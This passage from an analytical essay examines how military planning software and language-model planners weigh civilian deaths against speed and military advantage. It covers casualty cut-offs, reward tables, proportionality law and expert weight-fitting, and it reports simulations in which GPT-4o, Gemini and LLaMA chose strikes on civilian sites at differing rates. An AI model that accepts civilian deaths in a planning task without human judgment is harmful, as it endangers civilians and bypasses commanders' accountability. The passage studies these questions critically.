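The order of priorities did not always matter much. Newman and colleagues compared the model's plans with those of the human coordinators in 13 problems taken from two fleet exercises. The coordinators' plans often left tasks without missiles (eleven parts of tasks in one case) and were also worse on the lower-priority objectives. On these measures, the software's plans were better whatever the order.

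### Casualty estimates and cut-offs

Civilian harm has more often entered military planning as a limit than as a weight. The Joint Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), since replaced by a newer edition, sets out a five-level procedure that US forces use to estimate this harm. Analysts make an initial assessment, consider guided weapons in general, then assess the particular weapon and refine the result. At the fifth level, they estimate casualties using population density tables and a casualty factor for each class of weapon. Commanders must apply the method when they judge proportionality, the rule against attacks whose expected civilian harm would be excessive.

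The procedure only predicts deaths. For years, the military used a separate number, the non-combatant casualty cut-off value, to help decide how many were acceptable. If analysts expected a strike to kill more civilians than the cut-off, the officer in charge needed a higher authority's approval.

Defense Daily traces the number to October 7, 2001, the first day of the war in Afghanistan. A drone had found the Taliban leader Mullah Omar, but a military lawyer stopped the strike because four unidentified people were with Omar. Peter Gersten, a retired Air Force officer who ran the drone operations cell that day, said the four were bodyguards and that US Central Command held a conference some months later to agree on a "predetermined set of numbers". A commander could then use the number to answer a lawyer's objection immediately.

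The limit varied with the war and the target. It was 30 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) cites a reported limit of 35 for urban strikes in Afghanistan in 2008. Gersten told Defense Daily that the limit would have been 30 for Osama bin Laden and was typically zero for a low-level commander.

Israel has used limits of this kind too. In December 2024, The New York Times reported that an order issued on October 7, 2023 allowed mid-ranking officers to risk up to 20 civilian deaths in each strike, while limits in earlier conflicts had rarely reached 10. The Israeli military acknowledged that its rules had changed and said its forces had followed the law.

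A limit on expected civilian deaths affects the choice of plan very differently from a weight on them. Suppose a program may not choose any plan expected to kill more than 30 civilians. Plan P scores 50 on the military criteria. Plan Q scores 48 and is expected to kill 5 civilians. The table compares the limit with a weight that subtracts half a point for each expected death.

| Expected deaths under Plan P | Limit of 30, no weight | Half a point per death, no limit |
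|---|---|---|
| 29 | P wins, 50 to 48 | Q wins, 45.5 to 35.5 |
| 31 | Program discards P, Q wins | Q wins, 45.5 to 34.5 |

Below the limit, civilian deaths don't affect the score, so the program selects a plan with 24 more deaths to gain two points of military advantage. Two more deaths would then rule that plan out, whereas with the weight they would lower its score by only one point. But a weight alone doesn't cap the number of deaths. A third plan with a military score of 100 and 80 expected deaths would total 60 and beat both P and Q, while the limit would rule it out. A designer who wants to avoid both results needs a weight and a limit together.

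A sharp cut-off is awkward because the estimates are rough. Marc Garlasco, who worked on targeting for the 2003 invasion, told Defense Daily that his team used historical census figures and that the military does not check its predicted deaths against actual ones. The difference between 29 and 31 predicted deaths therefore means very little. A cut-off also doesn't help when the estimate is badly wrong. In March 2017, a US strike on two snipers in Mosul killed more than 100 civilians. The general who approved it did not know the civilians were in the building, and the investigating officer concluded that the general would have refused if he had known.

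The Pentagon dropped the cut-off values in 2018, and a spokesman told Defense Daily that it had not found them "effective or useful". David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, objected to the very low values used against Islamic State, arguing that they had prolonged the war and given the group more time to commit atrocities. Chris Woods of Airwars, which investigates civilian harm, said there was strong evidence that lower values lead to fewer civilian deaths. That is plausible, but the effect is hard to separate from that of the fighting itself, because the US relaxed its rules at the end of 2016, during the battle for Mosul, when deaths would probably have risen anyway.

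Senior officers and political leaders set these numbers, and the officers planning strikes knew them and could request exceptions. Gersten recalled waking General Lloyd Austin, then head of Central Command, to request a value of 15, and said that Austin left the judgment to him every time. If an engineer programs the same number as a hard limit, the software discards any plan that exceeds it before anyone sees the plan, so no officer knows there was an exception to request.

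### Rewards in learned planners

Some planning programs learn by trial and error in a simulation, a method called reinforcement learning. The designer writes a reward function, which adds or subtracts points for particular events, and training adjusts the program to collect as many points as it can. The number of points assigned to each event therefore determines how the program trades one outcome against another.

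*COA-GPT* (Goecks and Waytowich, 2024) includes such a table of points for a simulated US Army attack across a river, played in a modified version of the video game StarCraft II.

| Event | Points |
|---|---|
| Own unit advances over a bridge | +10 |
| Enemy unit destroyed | +10 |
| Own unit retreats over a bridge it had crossed | −10 |
| Own unit lost | −10 |

One friendly unit therefore counts the same as one enemy unit, whether it is a tank formation or a scout. A unit that crosses a bridge, destroys one enemy unit and is then destroyed itself earns a net 10 points, while a unit that stays on the near bank and survives earns nothing. Neither this score nor that of the Swedish planner in the previous section counts civilians, but the Swedish planner allows far heavier losses of its own forces, giving up five platoons to stop one.

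COA-GPT's plans came from OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, which had not trained on this score. Goecks and Waytowich used the points only to grade the results. Over 50 simulated battles for each version, the text-only version had a higher average total score than the earlier reinforcement-learning programs, even without human feedback, but it also lost more of its own units. Goecks and Waytowich suggest that its losses were higher because COA-GPT gave each unit one order at the start, while the other programs could adjust throughout the battle. The text-only version could lose more units and still score higher because the table deducts 10 points for each lost unit. A larger deduction might have changed the ranking of the methods.

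Newer designs do not necessarily state their trade-offs explicitly. Park and colleagues propose comparing plans by probability of success, estimated damage rates and reliability, considered together. As they describe the final architecture, however, the program selects the plan most likely to succeed and only then assesses its strengths and weaknesses. If engineers built exactly that, expected losses would not affect which plan came first, however high they were. The design includes civilian sites such as hospitals in its information about the battlefield but not in its criteria for choosing a plan.

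### Planners built on language models

A language model can propose or rank plans without calculating a score. Goecks and Waytowich instructed GPT-4 Turbo to produce acceptable plans, meaning plans that "balance cost and risk with advantage gained", but did not specify how much cost was acceptable for how much advantage. The model still had to produce a plan, so something in its training and the wording of the request settled the balance, and an engineer could not look that balance up as a number.

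The only remaining option is to infer the trade-off from the model's choices. Drinkall ran 90 simulated crises with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1, which newer models have since overtaken. In each simulation, one model played all six countries for 14 turns and chose up to three actions per country per turn from a list of 30. Ten of the actions were strikes on civilian sites or on sites with both civilian and military uses. Drinkall assigned each strike an expected number of civilian deaths based on three historical attacks, from 5 for a bridge on a supply route to 221 for a residential area.

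Given the same scenarios and options, the models chose differently. LLaMA 3.1 ordered an average of 3.47 strikes on purely civilian sites per simulation, compared with 1.50 for GPT-4o and 0.90 for Gemini 2.5. Only the gap between LLaMA and Gemini was statistically clear. Across civilian and dual-use strikes, the average expected death toll was 28.4 for LLaMA and 17.6 for Gemini. Drinkall concludes that choosing a model for such a system also means choosing what legal and moral risk to accept. An office that replaced one model with another to save money could therefore change how its planning software treats civilians without meaning to.

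The average also rose during the simulations, from 16.5 expected deaths per strike in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five, whereas a fixed weight would have stayed the same. The crises may have escalated and made each strike seem more valuable, so the rise does not prove that the models began to give civilian deaths less weight.

The comparison between models has the same problem. Drinkall's measure records the harm a model accepted but not the advantage expected in return, so it shows a tendency but not how much harm the model would accept for a given advantage. The casualty figures are also rough, as Drinkall acknowledges, and the models were general-purpose versions not adapted for military use.

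### Testing for a hidden exchange rate

A tester can look for an exchange rate without seeing the code by changing one predicted result at a time and watching when the ranking changes. Suppose Plans A and B both have no expected civilian deaths and are identical except that A is ten minutes faster, and the program ranks A first. The tester then raises A's expected deaths in small steps. If B overtakes A at two deaths, the program's exchange rate is five minutes per death.

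One such reversal is not enough to identify the rule, because either a weight or a hard limit could produce it. The tester therefore repeats the test with A twenty minutes faster.

| What happens as Plan A's expected deaths rise | Likely rule |
|---|---|
| B overtakes at two deaths, then at four when A's lead in time doubles | Constant exchange rate |
| B overtakes at the same number of deaths, whatever A's lead | Hard limit |
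| B overtakes at the smallest difference in deaths | Strict order, with civilian harm above time |
| B never overtakes | Civilian harm left out, or ranked below time |

If the reversal comes later, but not proportionally later, the exchange rate probably varies with the situation, as it does when a program scores risk on a logarithmic scale. The other plans should stay the same throughout, because some programs base their scales on the options they compare.

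A language model takes more trials to test because it may give different answers to the same question, and the wording or the order of the plans can affect its choice. The tester has to repeat the question many times, varying the wording and the order, and record how often the model chooses A at each number of deaths. The result is a range of death counts over which the choice gradually shifts from A to B. Each new version of the model requires a new test.

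Programs that predict an attack's results themselves are even harder to test, because the tester may be unable to enter the number of deaths. The tester can instead change the situation, for example by placing a village beside the bridge, and see whether the plan changes. If it does not, the program may have given the villagers no weight or predicted that the attack would not harm them. The tester can distinguish between these explanations only by checking the program's predictions.

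## Why choosing a weight is a moral judgment

A tester who finds that a program accepts one expected civilian death to save five minutes still has to decide whether five minutes is too little to justify a death. More trials would only give a more exact measurement of the same rate.

In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that ordinary science involves a similar judgment. Because evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, he reasoned, a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it should be depends on how bad a mistake would be. People should demand far more evidence that a drug contains no lethal amount of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. The test results don't determine how much evidence is enough, so whoever sets that threshold is weighing one kind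 of error against another.

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey argued in 1956 that scientists don't have to accept hypotheses at all. They can report how probable each one is and leave the decision to the people who must act. Planning software could work the same way, by displaying each plan's predicted results without a score. Once the program ranks the plans, Jeffrey's argument no longer applies, because the ranking depends on how much each result counts.

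For planning software, the argument has four premises:

1. A program that ranks plans differing in speed, losses, chance of success and civilian harm needs exchange rates among them.
2. Neither measurement nor law fixes those rates.
3. When lives depend on the choice among the rates left open, that choice is a moral judgment.
4. Whoever fixes the rate makes that judgment, knowingly or not.

### Rankings that don't depend on the weights

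A plan that is best on every criterion ranks first under any positive weights, so ranking doesn't always require an exchange rate. A critic could even argue that weights hardly ever matter, and there is evidence for this from outside the military. *A principles-based model of ethical considerations in military decision making* (Reed, Petty and colleagues, 2016) cites the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who found that simple weighted sums could outperform human judges even with randomly chosen weights, as long as the inputs were suitable. One of Dawes's formulas used only students' grades and test scores to predict how the faculty would rate them.

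Students with high grades tend to have high test scores too, so most sensible weights rank them in roughly the same order. But each plan on a Pareto front gains on one criterion by giving something up on another, so the weights matter most there. Dawes could also check the predictions against the faculty's actual ratings, but planners cannot use later events to check how many minutes a life was worth.

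The critic is right about many individual weights, and switching points show which ones. But a designer who presets a weight can't calculate switching points for missions that nobody has planned yet.

### Values with no common measure

Some philosophers doubt that there is always a rate for trading one value against another. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz proposed a test for values that have no common measure. Suppose neither of two options is better than the other. If they are equal, a small improvement to one should make it better than the other. If it doesn't, the options were not equal, and no single scale can rank them.

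In the earlier three-plan example, Plan A takes 10 minutes and kills an average of three civilians, while Plan B takes 25 minutes and kills an average of 0.5. Plan B also has a lower chance of success and higher expected aircraft losses. With those drawbacks converted into minutes at the example's rates, Plan B has a disadvantage equivalent to 45 minutes, or 18 minutes for each death avoided. An officer might be unable to call either plan better. If the plans were equally good, cutting one minute from Plan A would make it the better one, yet the officer would probably still hesitate. By Raz's test, there is no true number of minutes per life for a designer to find in such a case.

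A program that scores both plans will still rank one above the other. If no correct rate exists, the designer must have chosen the rate in the program rather than discovered it. The objection therefore supports the claim that setting a weight is a value judgment, and it counts against presenting a weight as a measurement.

People can choose between plans without having a fixed rate for trading minutes against deaths. An officer who picks Plan B has shown, at most, that avoiding one death was worth 18 minutes or more in this case. The officer may choose differently tomorrow, for reasons that no formula includes. But a program with a single score ranks every pair of plans, including plans that nobody has thought of yet.

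A designer who is unsure of the weight can enter a range, such as 10 to 30 minutes per death. The program can then leave Plans A and B unranked, because their switching rate of 18 minutes falls inside the range, and still rank any pair whose order is the same across the whole range. Somebody then has to defend the two ends of the range, which is easier than defending a single figure.

### A legal rule without a number

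The law of war does not set a rate for weighing civilian harm against military advantage. Article 51(5)(b) of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions prohibits attacks whose expected civilian harm would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated", but it gives no unit for military advantage and no ratio of harm to advantage. Gillard (2018), writing for the think tank Chatham House, calls the essence of this rule uncontroversial but the balancing of its two sides extremely complex.

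Lawyers had to face this gap after NATO bombed Yugoslavia in 1999. A committee reviewed the campaign for the prosecutor of the UN war crimes tribunal, the ICTY. Its report lists four questions that remain open even after everyone agrees to apply the rule:

- what relative values to assign to military advantage and civilian harm
- what to include in the totals
- over what time and area to measure
- how far commanders must expose their own forces to danger to spare civilians

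Anyone who writes an objective function covering civilian harm has to answer all four.

The committee expected human rights lawyers and experienced commanders to weigh military advantage and harm to civilians differently. It thought even commanders might disagree in close cases if their doctrine, combat experience or national history differed. It suggested relying on the judgment of a "reasonable military commander". Courts can use that standard to review a decision, but it doesn't give engineers a numerical weight to enter in the software.

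The law rules out some rates. In the committee's example, bombing a refugee camp is obviously illegal if the camp's only military significance is that people there knit socks for soldiers. At the other extreme, a farmer plowing a field nearby doesn't make it illegal to attack an ammunition dump. The committee also expected reasonable commanders to agree in many cases that harm was clearly disproportionate. A program that gave civilian deaths no weight, and had no hard limit on them, could easily recommend a clearly disproportionate attack. Between the extremes, many rates are defensible.

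A preset rate raises another legal difficulty because it applies to every strike. In January 2000, the tribunal's judges suggested in the Kupreškić case that repeated attacks in the gray area between clearly lawful and clearly unlawful might together violate international law. The committee replied that lawful attacks do not become a crime just because they accumulate, and it read the passage as calling for an overall assessment of civilian victims against the goals of the campaign. Commanders who judge each strike separately will probably be stricter on some days than on others. A program with a rate near the permissive edge would apply that rate to every strike, so the whole campaign could end up in the gray area.

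Some settings merely encode doctrine, and engineers might say the same of all their weights. If doctrine bars strikes within 200 meters of a hospital, the engineer who programs that limit adds no judgment about how much patients matter. But doctrine on proportionality mostly repeats the legal rule. *ARMOR 2025* (2026), a set of questions for testing language models against military doctrine, includes one about a target whose destruction would probably cause 15 civilian casualties and bring a significant military advantage. The answer key allows the attack only if the harm is not excessive and the unit takes feasible precautions, but it doesn't specify whether 15 casualties would be excessive.

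Lawyers give commanders little beyond the proportionality rule itself. Adams, in an article on the ethics of proportionality, describes a targeting cell where the staff expects civilian deaths. The staff presents the target's value and the casualty estimate, the lawyer repeats the rule the commander already knows, and the room falls silent while the commander decides. INSS's *Proportionality in Warfare*, a 2023 explainer from an Israeli security institute, likewise states that there is no general formula and that people usually decide case by case. Casualty cut-offs came closest to an official number, but they determined who had to approve a strike, not how much each death counted.

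Officials sometimes give a ratio of deaths instead. In December 2023, an Israeli military spokesman, Jonathan Conricus, called a ratio of two Palestinian civilians killed for every Hamas fighter "tremendously positive". JURIST's *Gaza Exposes the Limits and Dangers of IHL’s Proportionality Rule* (2025) takes this to confirm that Israel considered the ratio proportionate, though it allows that Conricus may have meant the proportionality of the war as self-defense. The rule on attacks compares expected harm with the advantage from a particular attack. In either case, a ratio of deaths is not the rate that rule requires, because the death of one fighter may bring a large advantage or almost none. Lieber Institute's *What Aggregate Civilian-Combatant Ratios Tell Us, And What They Don’t* argues that aggregate ratios can justify an investigation but can't establish proportionality without analysis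 of individual incidents.

### Experts and the missing coefficient

Experts might share a number in practice even if no official one exists. Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues (2020), in *Unreliable protection*, tested whether they do. They surveyed 289 academic experts on the law and ethics of war from 11 countries, 234 American and Israeli military officers, and 960 US citizens. The participants read two wartime scenarios and judged how much collateral damage to civilians would be legitimate in each. Statman and colleagues then checked whether the experts' answers converged, were sensitive to the relevant factors, and were robust against bias.

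The academics and officers understood the principle in the abstract and considered the factors that ought to matter. The laypeople did worse on this. But neither the academics nor the officers came reasonably close to agreement on the judgments themselves. According to the Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals*, Israeli officers tolerated fewer civilian casualties than American officers did, and American and non-American academics also differed widely.

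Sulitzeanu-Kenan described the missing piece as a coefficient that, multiplied by a target's military value, would give the permitted number of civilian casualties. Planning software needs this kind of exchange rate. "Nobody can actually say what this number should be," Sulitzeanu-Kenan said. These experts could tell a designer which considerations belong in the formula, but they would give very different weights.

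A survey is an imperfect guide to real decisions because its respondents have no staff to consult and no lives depend on their answers. Commanders might agree more often after discussing a case with colleagues. Two people may also give different numbers because they disagree about the target's value, even though they agree on how much a life counts. That would not help a designer much, because the program also needs a figure for military value, which Sulitzeanu-Kenan considers subjective too.

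Scholars have responded to this disagreement in different ways. *In Bello Proportionality* (2022), a philosophical follow-up, argues that the disagreement casts serious doubt on whether experts can give practical guidance. It proposes treating proportionality as a matter of virtue ethics, which starts from good character instead of rules or calculations. Amichai Cohen of the Israel Democracy Institute would focus on the process before an attack and the investigation afterward. Both proposals could improve decisions, but neither supplies a value for the weight.

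### Fitting weights to expert judgment

An engineer could accept that experts disagree and still look for the weights that fit their judgments best. The US Army funded an attempt to do this, which Reed and Jones (2013), in *Toward Modeling and Automating Ethical Decision Making*, describe. Researchers at the University of Alabama in Huntsville built the "Metric of Evil", a program that compares two courses of action and reports which is the lesser evil. They defined evil as harm that the actor intends or could anticipate, and calculated it as

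E = Σ nᵢ^D mᵢ^F wᵢ

Here nᵢ is the amount of one kind of harm, such as the number of civilians killed, and wᵢ is its weight. The number mᵢ depends on whether the harm was intended, anticipated or neither, and F adjusts how much this matters. If D is less than 1, each further harm of the same kind adds less than the one before. The researchers chose 27 kinds of harm, including casualties on all sides, homelessness, damage to buildings, and violations of laws and treaties. Users estimate how much of each harm an action would cause, but by design they cannot change the weights.

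To set the weights, the team recruited 35 experts. Twenty were Army officers, noncommissioned officers and Army civilians, and the other 15 were religious professionals and professors. Each read about two of four historical cases, which included the Bay of Pigs invasion and the US campaign in Afghanistan. The experts rated on a five-point scale whether one group's actions were more evil than another's, such as whether the United States' actions were more evil than the Taliban's. The team then adjusted the weights step by step until the program agreed with the experts as often as possible. The program counted as agreeing if it picked the same side as the expert, even if it differed on how much more evil that side was.

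This produced two sets of weights, one in which every kind of harm had to keep some weight and another in which weights could fall to zero.

| Harm | Every harm counts | Weights can be zero |
|---|---|---|
| Non-combatants killed | 30% | 90% |
| Non-combatants wounded | 8% | 0% |
| Non-combatants captured or missing | 2% | 7% |
| Own soldiers killed | 2% | 0% |
| Enemy soldiers killed | 2% | 0% |
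| Enemy soldiers captured or missing | 1% | 3% |
| The other 21 harms | 55% | 0% |

The set with zeros matched the experts better and also compared favorably with their average judgment. Yet it gives no weight to wounded civilians or to the deaths of one's own soldiers, which hardly any officer would endorse if asked directly. The fitting procedure selected weights only for how well they reproduced verdicts on four cases, and they could do that without counting those harms.

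The best-fitting value of D in this set was 0.5, so the program takes the square root of each amount of harm. The first civilian death adds as much to the score as deaths 101 through 121 combined. Reed and Jones conclude that whether a harm occurred mattered much more than its amount, but they caution that four cases and 35 experts don't support strong generalizations. Some experts had trouble with the definition of evil and substituted their own.

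The formula counts many kinds of harm but not speed, success or military advantage, so planners could not use even perfect weights to determine how much harm is acceptable for a given advantage. One participant raised this problem by asking how many casualties the defense of democracy, communism or a warlord's power would justify.

Reed and colleagues later built a second model, which scores plans by how far they violate the principles of avoiding harm to civilians, military necessity, proportionality and a reasonable prospect of success. They collected answers from 141 people and used those of the 51 military experts and 35 humanities experts as the standard. Each of the six scenarios forced a choice between two principles. In one, an army could retake a village by ground assault, causing about 700 civilian casualties, or force the occupiers out by bombing their base, causing about 5,000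 combatant casualties and no civilian casualties.

The experts again disagreed greatly with one another. The new model still reproduced their judgments better than the Metric of Evil did, but it was tested on the same scenarios that supplied its weights. No principle dominated, not even the one against harming civilians, whereas civilian deaths had accounted for 90% of the weight in the Metric of Evil. The two models count different things, so their weights aren't directly comparable, but the importance of civilian harm clearly depended on how the researchers set up the comparison.

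The result also depends on what the question means. Reed and colleagues treat the 5,000 combatant casualties in the village scenario as a violation of proportionality, but INSS points out that under the legal rule, harm to enemy forces does not count against an attack and may even be part of its benefit. Weights fitted to these answers would therefore not apply proportionality as the law defines it.

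Fitting the weights to experts' answers is still better than leaving a default in place, because others can check who answered, which cases they judged, and how well the weights match their answers. But somebody has to decide which experts to ask and how to combine their answers when they disagree. Reed and Jones acknowledge this, describing the program's verdicts as relative to a baseline morality, in this case one meant to support American military operations.

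### Soldiers' risk against civilians' lives

Philosophers have directly debated one exchange rate, how much risk soldiers should accept to spare enemy civilians. Suppose an air strike on a militant group's base would kill two civilians on average and no soldiers, while a ground raid would kill an average of 0.2 civilians and 0.3 soldiers. If nothing else differs, the program ranks the raid first only if its weight for a soldier's death is less than six times its weight for a civilian's.

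In 2005, Asa Kasher, a philosopher at Tel Aviv University, and Amos Yadlin, an Israeli general, published a doctrine for fighting terrorists who live among civilians. After the Gaza war of 2008–2009, the philosophers Avishai Margalit and Michael Walzer criticized it in The New York Review of Books, which then printed an exchange between the pairs. Kasher and Yadlin wrote that an army must make effective efforts to limit civilian harm, and they cited leaflets, warning fire and more than 150,000 phone calls in Gaza. They argued that after such efforts, the state has no justification for endangering its troops in territory it doesn't effectively control. They added that many Israeli soldiers are conscripts, and that the state owes these citizens in uniform a compelling reason for risking their lives.

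Kasher and Yadlin denied that they put their own soldiers' safety above that of the other side's civilians. They said that where the state has effective control, it is responsible for all inhabitants, and any collateral damage is illegitimate. Walzer (2016) nevertheless reads their position on Gaza as requiring "zero" additional risk from soldiers. On that reading, an army that has given its warnings never has a duty to choose a raid over a strike, however many civilians the raid would spare.

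Margalit and Walzer replied that warnings are not enough. Some people always stay because they are old or sick, are caring for someone who is, or have nowhere to go. An army that takes their lives seriously has to check whether anyone has stayed, and this will probably put soldiers at risk. Margalit and Walzer also argued that civilians' citizenship is irrelevant when soldiers impose risks on them. *Three Problems with the “As-If” Thesis of Proportionality* (2014) states the resulting test as a rule that commanders should accept only as much collateral damage as they would if the civilians were citizens of their own state. Wolfendale, in *Why all Civilian Lives Matter Equally, According to a Military Ethicist*, applies a similar test to Gaza. If Israel would not attack a Hamas base under an Israeli hospital with Israeli civilians at risk, it should not attack one under a Palestinian hospital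 either.

This test determines how to weigh civilians against one another, but not against soldiers. An army could treat all civilians alike and still count a soldier's life as equal to one civilian life, or to ten. Kasher and Yadlin (2016) press this point in a later reply, *Human Life in the War on Terrorism*, asking why a soldier's life should be worth less than that of a terrorist's neighbor. They assign responsibility for the danger first to the terrorists who operate among civilians. Margalit and Walzer accept that states have special duties to their own citizens. In their reply to Avineri, Sternhell and colleagues, they said that the United States owes health care to its own citizens but not to Afghans. In their view, a duty to do more for one's own people doesn't justify imposing greater risks on others.

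The law is unclear on how far a state may protect its soldiers when this significantly increases civilian deaths, according to Bohrer and Osiel in *Proportionality in Military Force at War's Multiple Levels*. NATO faced a version of this problem in 1999, when its aircraft flew above 15,000 feet for part of the campaign. The tribunal's review committee found nothing inherently unlawful in staying out of reach of air defenses, but it held that commanders still had a duty to take practicable measures to distinguish military targets from civilians.

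Both sides could agree on every casualty estimate for the raid and the strike and still disagree about what a state owes to its conscripts and to strangers, so better predictions would not end this argument either. If a program's score includes both own losses and civilian harm, its weights imply an answer to that question. For example, the better-fitting weights in the Metric of Evil set the value of soldiers' deaths at zero, a position that neither Kasher and Yadlin nor Margalit and Walzer defend.

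### Fixing a rate without noticing

Choosing among the rates the law permits is still a moral judgment when the choice affects how many people are expected to die. In the three-plan example, a rate of 10 minutes per death puts Plan A first and a rate of 30 minutes puts Plan B first. The lower rate means 2.5 more expected deaths. People near the target could fairly demand a reason for choosing it, and its legality would explain only why it was available. By contrast, it makes little difference to anyone which side of the road a country drives on, as long as all drivers use the same one. Several rates may be morally defensible, and some weights, such as one that trades fuel against maintenance costs, may raise no moral question.

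An engineer who leaves four weights at 0.25 makes a moral judgment, even though the engineer may never have thought about civilians, because the default fixes how many minutes a life is worth. It does so even if nobody has considered any reasons for the figure. Similarly, a laboratory that uses the same evidence threshold out of habit still accepts the errors that come with it, so Rudner's argument applies to it as much as to a laboratory that chose the threshold carefully. Whether the engineer is to blame is a separate question that depends partly on what the engineer knew and who approved the setting.

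Dorsey (2025) argues in *Proportionality under Pressure*, a policy note for an international commission on military AI, that nobody can determine proportionality in advance with absolute arithmetic values, because the law requires a judgment about each case. On this view, even a carefully chosen preset weight is set before anyone knows the facts that should inform it. Dorsey accepts that proportionality judgments are hard for commanders but considers the difficulty intentional, given what is at stake.

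The note describes AI as part of a longer trend toward using numbers in targeting, which also includes casualty cut-offs, blast-radius calculations and risk matrices. Dorsey warns that a number can influence commanders even when they are free to reject it. A commander may anchor on an early casualty estimate and adjust too little when new information arrives. Commanders may also assume that the software has accounted for everything relevant, and lose some of their own skill at weighing harm against advantage.

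These warnings are plausible, but the note supports them with legal analysis, other researchers' work and conversations with senior military legal advisers, not with an experiment comparing commanders with and without such software. Some of its contrasts are also too sharp. For example, Dorsey writes that deterministic data processing disallows any kind of uncertainty, yet planning programs routinely calculate with probabilities.

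Avoiding numbers doesn't protect civilians consistently either. The experts whom Statman and colleagues surveyed had general principles and their own judgment to rely on, and they still disagreed widely. A written weight at least gives people something definite to challenge, and Reed and Jones say that one purpose of the Metric of Evil is to make unconscious priorities explicit. People who use the program lose that benefit if they don't know the weight exists.

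## Who sets the weights and who approves them

Staff officers used weights to compare plans long before software did. In the US Army the usual tool is the decision matrix, a table of each plan's rating on each criterion. Under the 2022 edition of Field Manual 5-0, the Army's planning manual, the chief of staff or executive officer normally proposes the criteria and their weights during mission analysis, before anyone has developed a plan. The commander sees both at the briefing that closes mission analysis and can change them. After wargaming the plans, staff officers rate them against one another, multiply the ratings by the weights and add up the results for each plan. The commander hears the comparison and the staff's recommendation at a later briefing, then decides.

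The Army therefore presets its weights too, though only hours or days ahead, to limit bias. An officer who already favors a plan could otherwise choose weights that make it win. The drawback, which Kewley and colleagues identified in their work on Army simulations, is that experts revise their priorities once they picture the results. The manual warns that officers often change their minds about the weights as they study the plans closely, so planners shouldn't draw conclusions from the totals alone.

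In the manual's sample matrix, the better of two plans on a criterion gets a 1, the other gets a 2, and the plan with the lowest total wins. The table below applies that method to the three invented plans from earlier. Plan A is fast and kills an average of three civilians, Plan C is slow and kills an average of 0.1, and Plan B is between them on both speed and deaths.

| Criterion | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C |
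|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Chance of success | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Expected aircraft losses | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Expected civilian deaths | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Total with equal weights | 6 | 9 | 9 |
| Total with civilian deaths weighted 3 | 12 | 13 | 11 |

Plan A wins until the weight on civilian deaths reaches 2.5, and Plan C wins above that. Plan B never wins, although the weighted sum in the earlier example put it first over a wide range of weights. Ranks also leave out the size of a difference, so every number in the table would stay the same if Plan A killed 30 civilians instead of 3.

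A matrix of ranks does not set how many minutes are worth one death, so officers weigh time against deaths themselves when they discuss the plans. A staff makes a new matrix for each mission, while the designers of scoring software fix one rate for every mission.

### From requirement to use

No public document traces a single weight in a fielded system from the first requirement to an approved strike. The stages below are a reconstruction based on how the Department of Defense usually buys and installs software. The last column lists records that probably exist but that outsiders can rarely obtain.

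| Stage | Who can set the weight | Likely grounds | Record left behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement | Future users and the program office | Doctrine, past operations, cost | Statement of needs, often without a number |
| Vendor design | Engineers and product managers | Published formulas, earlier products, convenience | Source code and design notes, usually at the firm |
| Tuning in tests | Engineers responding to evaluators | Better test results | Test report, perhaps a history of versions |
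| Installation | Vendor's field staff or military administrators | The default, local orders | Configuration file |
| Unit settings | Staff officers, if the software lets them | Commander's guidance, habit | Log of changes, if the software keeps one |
| Use | Operator or commander, if the software lets them | The mission at hand | Approved plan, perhaps without its weights |

Requirements are the natural place to set an exchange rate between objectives. The department's 2020 instruction on software acquisition calls for future users to provide a statement of the capabilities they need and an agreement on how they will take part in development. It also calls for an assessment, at least once a year, of whether the software has been worth its cost. Users could write into any of these documents how many minutes of delay they would accept to avoid one expected civilian death. They are more likely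 to request a program that achieves the mission with minimal risk to civilians, which leaves the vendor to set the rate.

The vendor's engineers can't leave a weight blank, because the program won't run without a number. They may copy one from a published formula or an earlier product, or enter equal weights until somebody objects. Coding assistants make it easier for a weight to get into the software without anyone choosing it. If an engineer asks one for a function that ranks plans, the assistant will probably fill in starting values too, and an engineer who checks only that the code runs will keep them. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's procedures took effect on September 8. A review of such code would catch an arbitrary weight only if the reviewer looked for one.

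Blanchard and Bruun (2025), of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), point out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* that both kinds of system can move targeting decisions to the design stage, long before deployment. They add that a design choice may cause harm even when no person errs and no component fails. Decision support systems are meant to simplify the battlefield for their users, so someone has to choose what to leave out.

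Commentators disagree about how much of this is the designers' responsibility. The journalist Katrina Manson, in her book *Project Maven*, argues that pointing to policy choices about acceptable targets and casualties shifts responsibility away from the people who design and use AI. A reviewer in Inside Story disagrees, arguing that policy and design aren't separate because the settings result from choices by designers and users. The reviewer's description fits weights better. A policy of accepting a certain risk to civilians has no effect on a ranked list until somebody turns it into a number, and that person will usually have to interpret the policy. But this also supports Manson's worry, because an engineer who interprets a vague policy can't fairly present the result as someone else's decision.

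After delivery, units with very different missions may receive the same default weights. A weight on delay that suits a corps defending against a tank attack may be far too high for a raid that could wait until morning. In April 2025, Emelia Probasco and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) recommended that militaries establish criteria for deciding which AI systems to deploy and when. Settings need similar criteria, because a commander's tolerance for risk changes between operations and sometimes within one. A unit that raises the weight on speed during an emergency also needs a reason and a date for lowering it. Otherwise, the unit that relieves it may keep using the emergency setting as its normal one.

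People who know how a score works can also influence it without changing the weights. Gallitelli (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, describes how US forces in Vietnam used the enemy body count to measure progress. Units exaggerated enemy deaths and minimized their own losses to please superiors, and a later study found that only 2% of American commanders considered the count an effective measure. An officer who wants a strike approved could likewise lower the estimate of civilian deaths until the plan ranked first, and even a well-chosen weight would then have little effect. This is a reason to keep the estimates with the weights and to have different people produce them.

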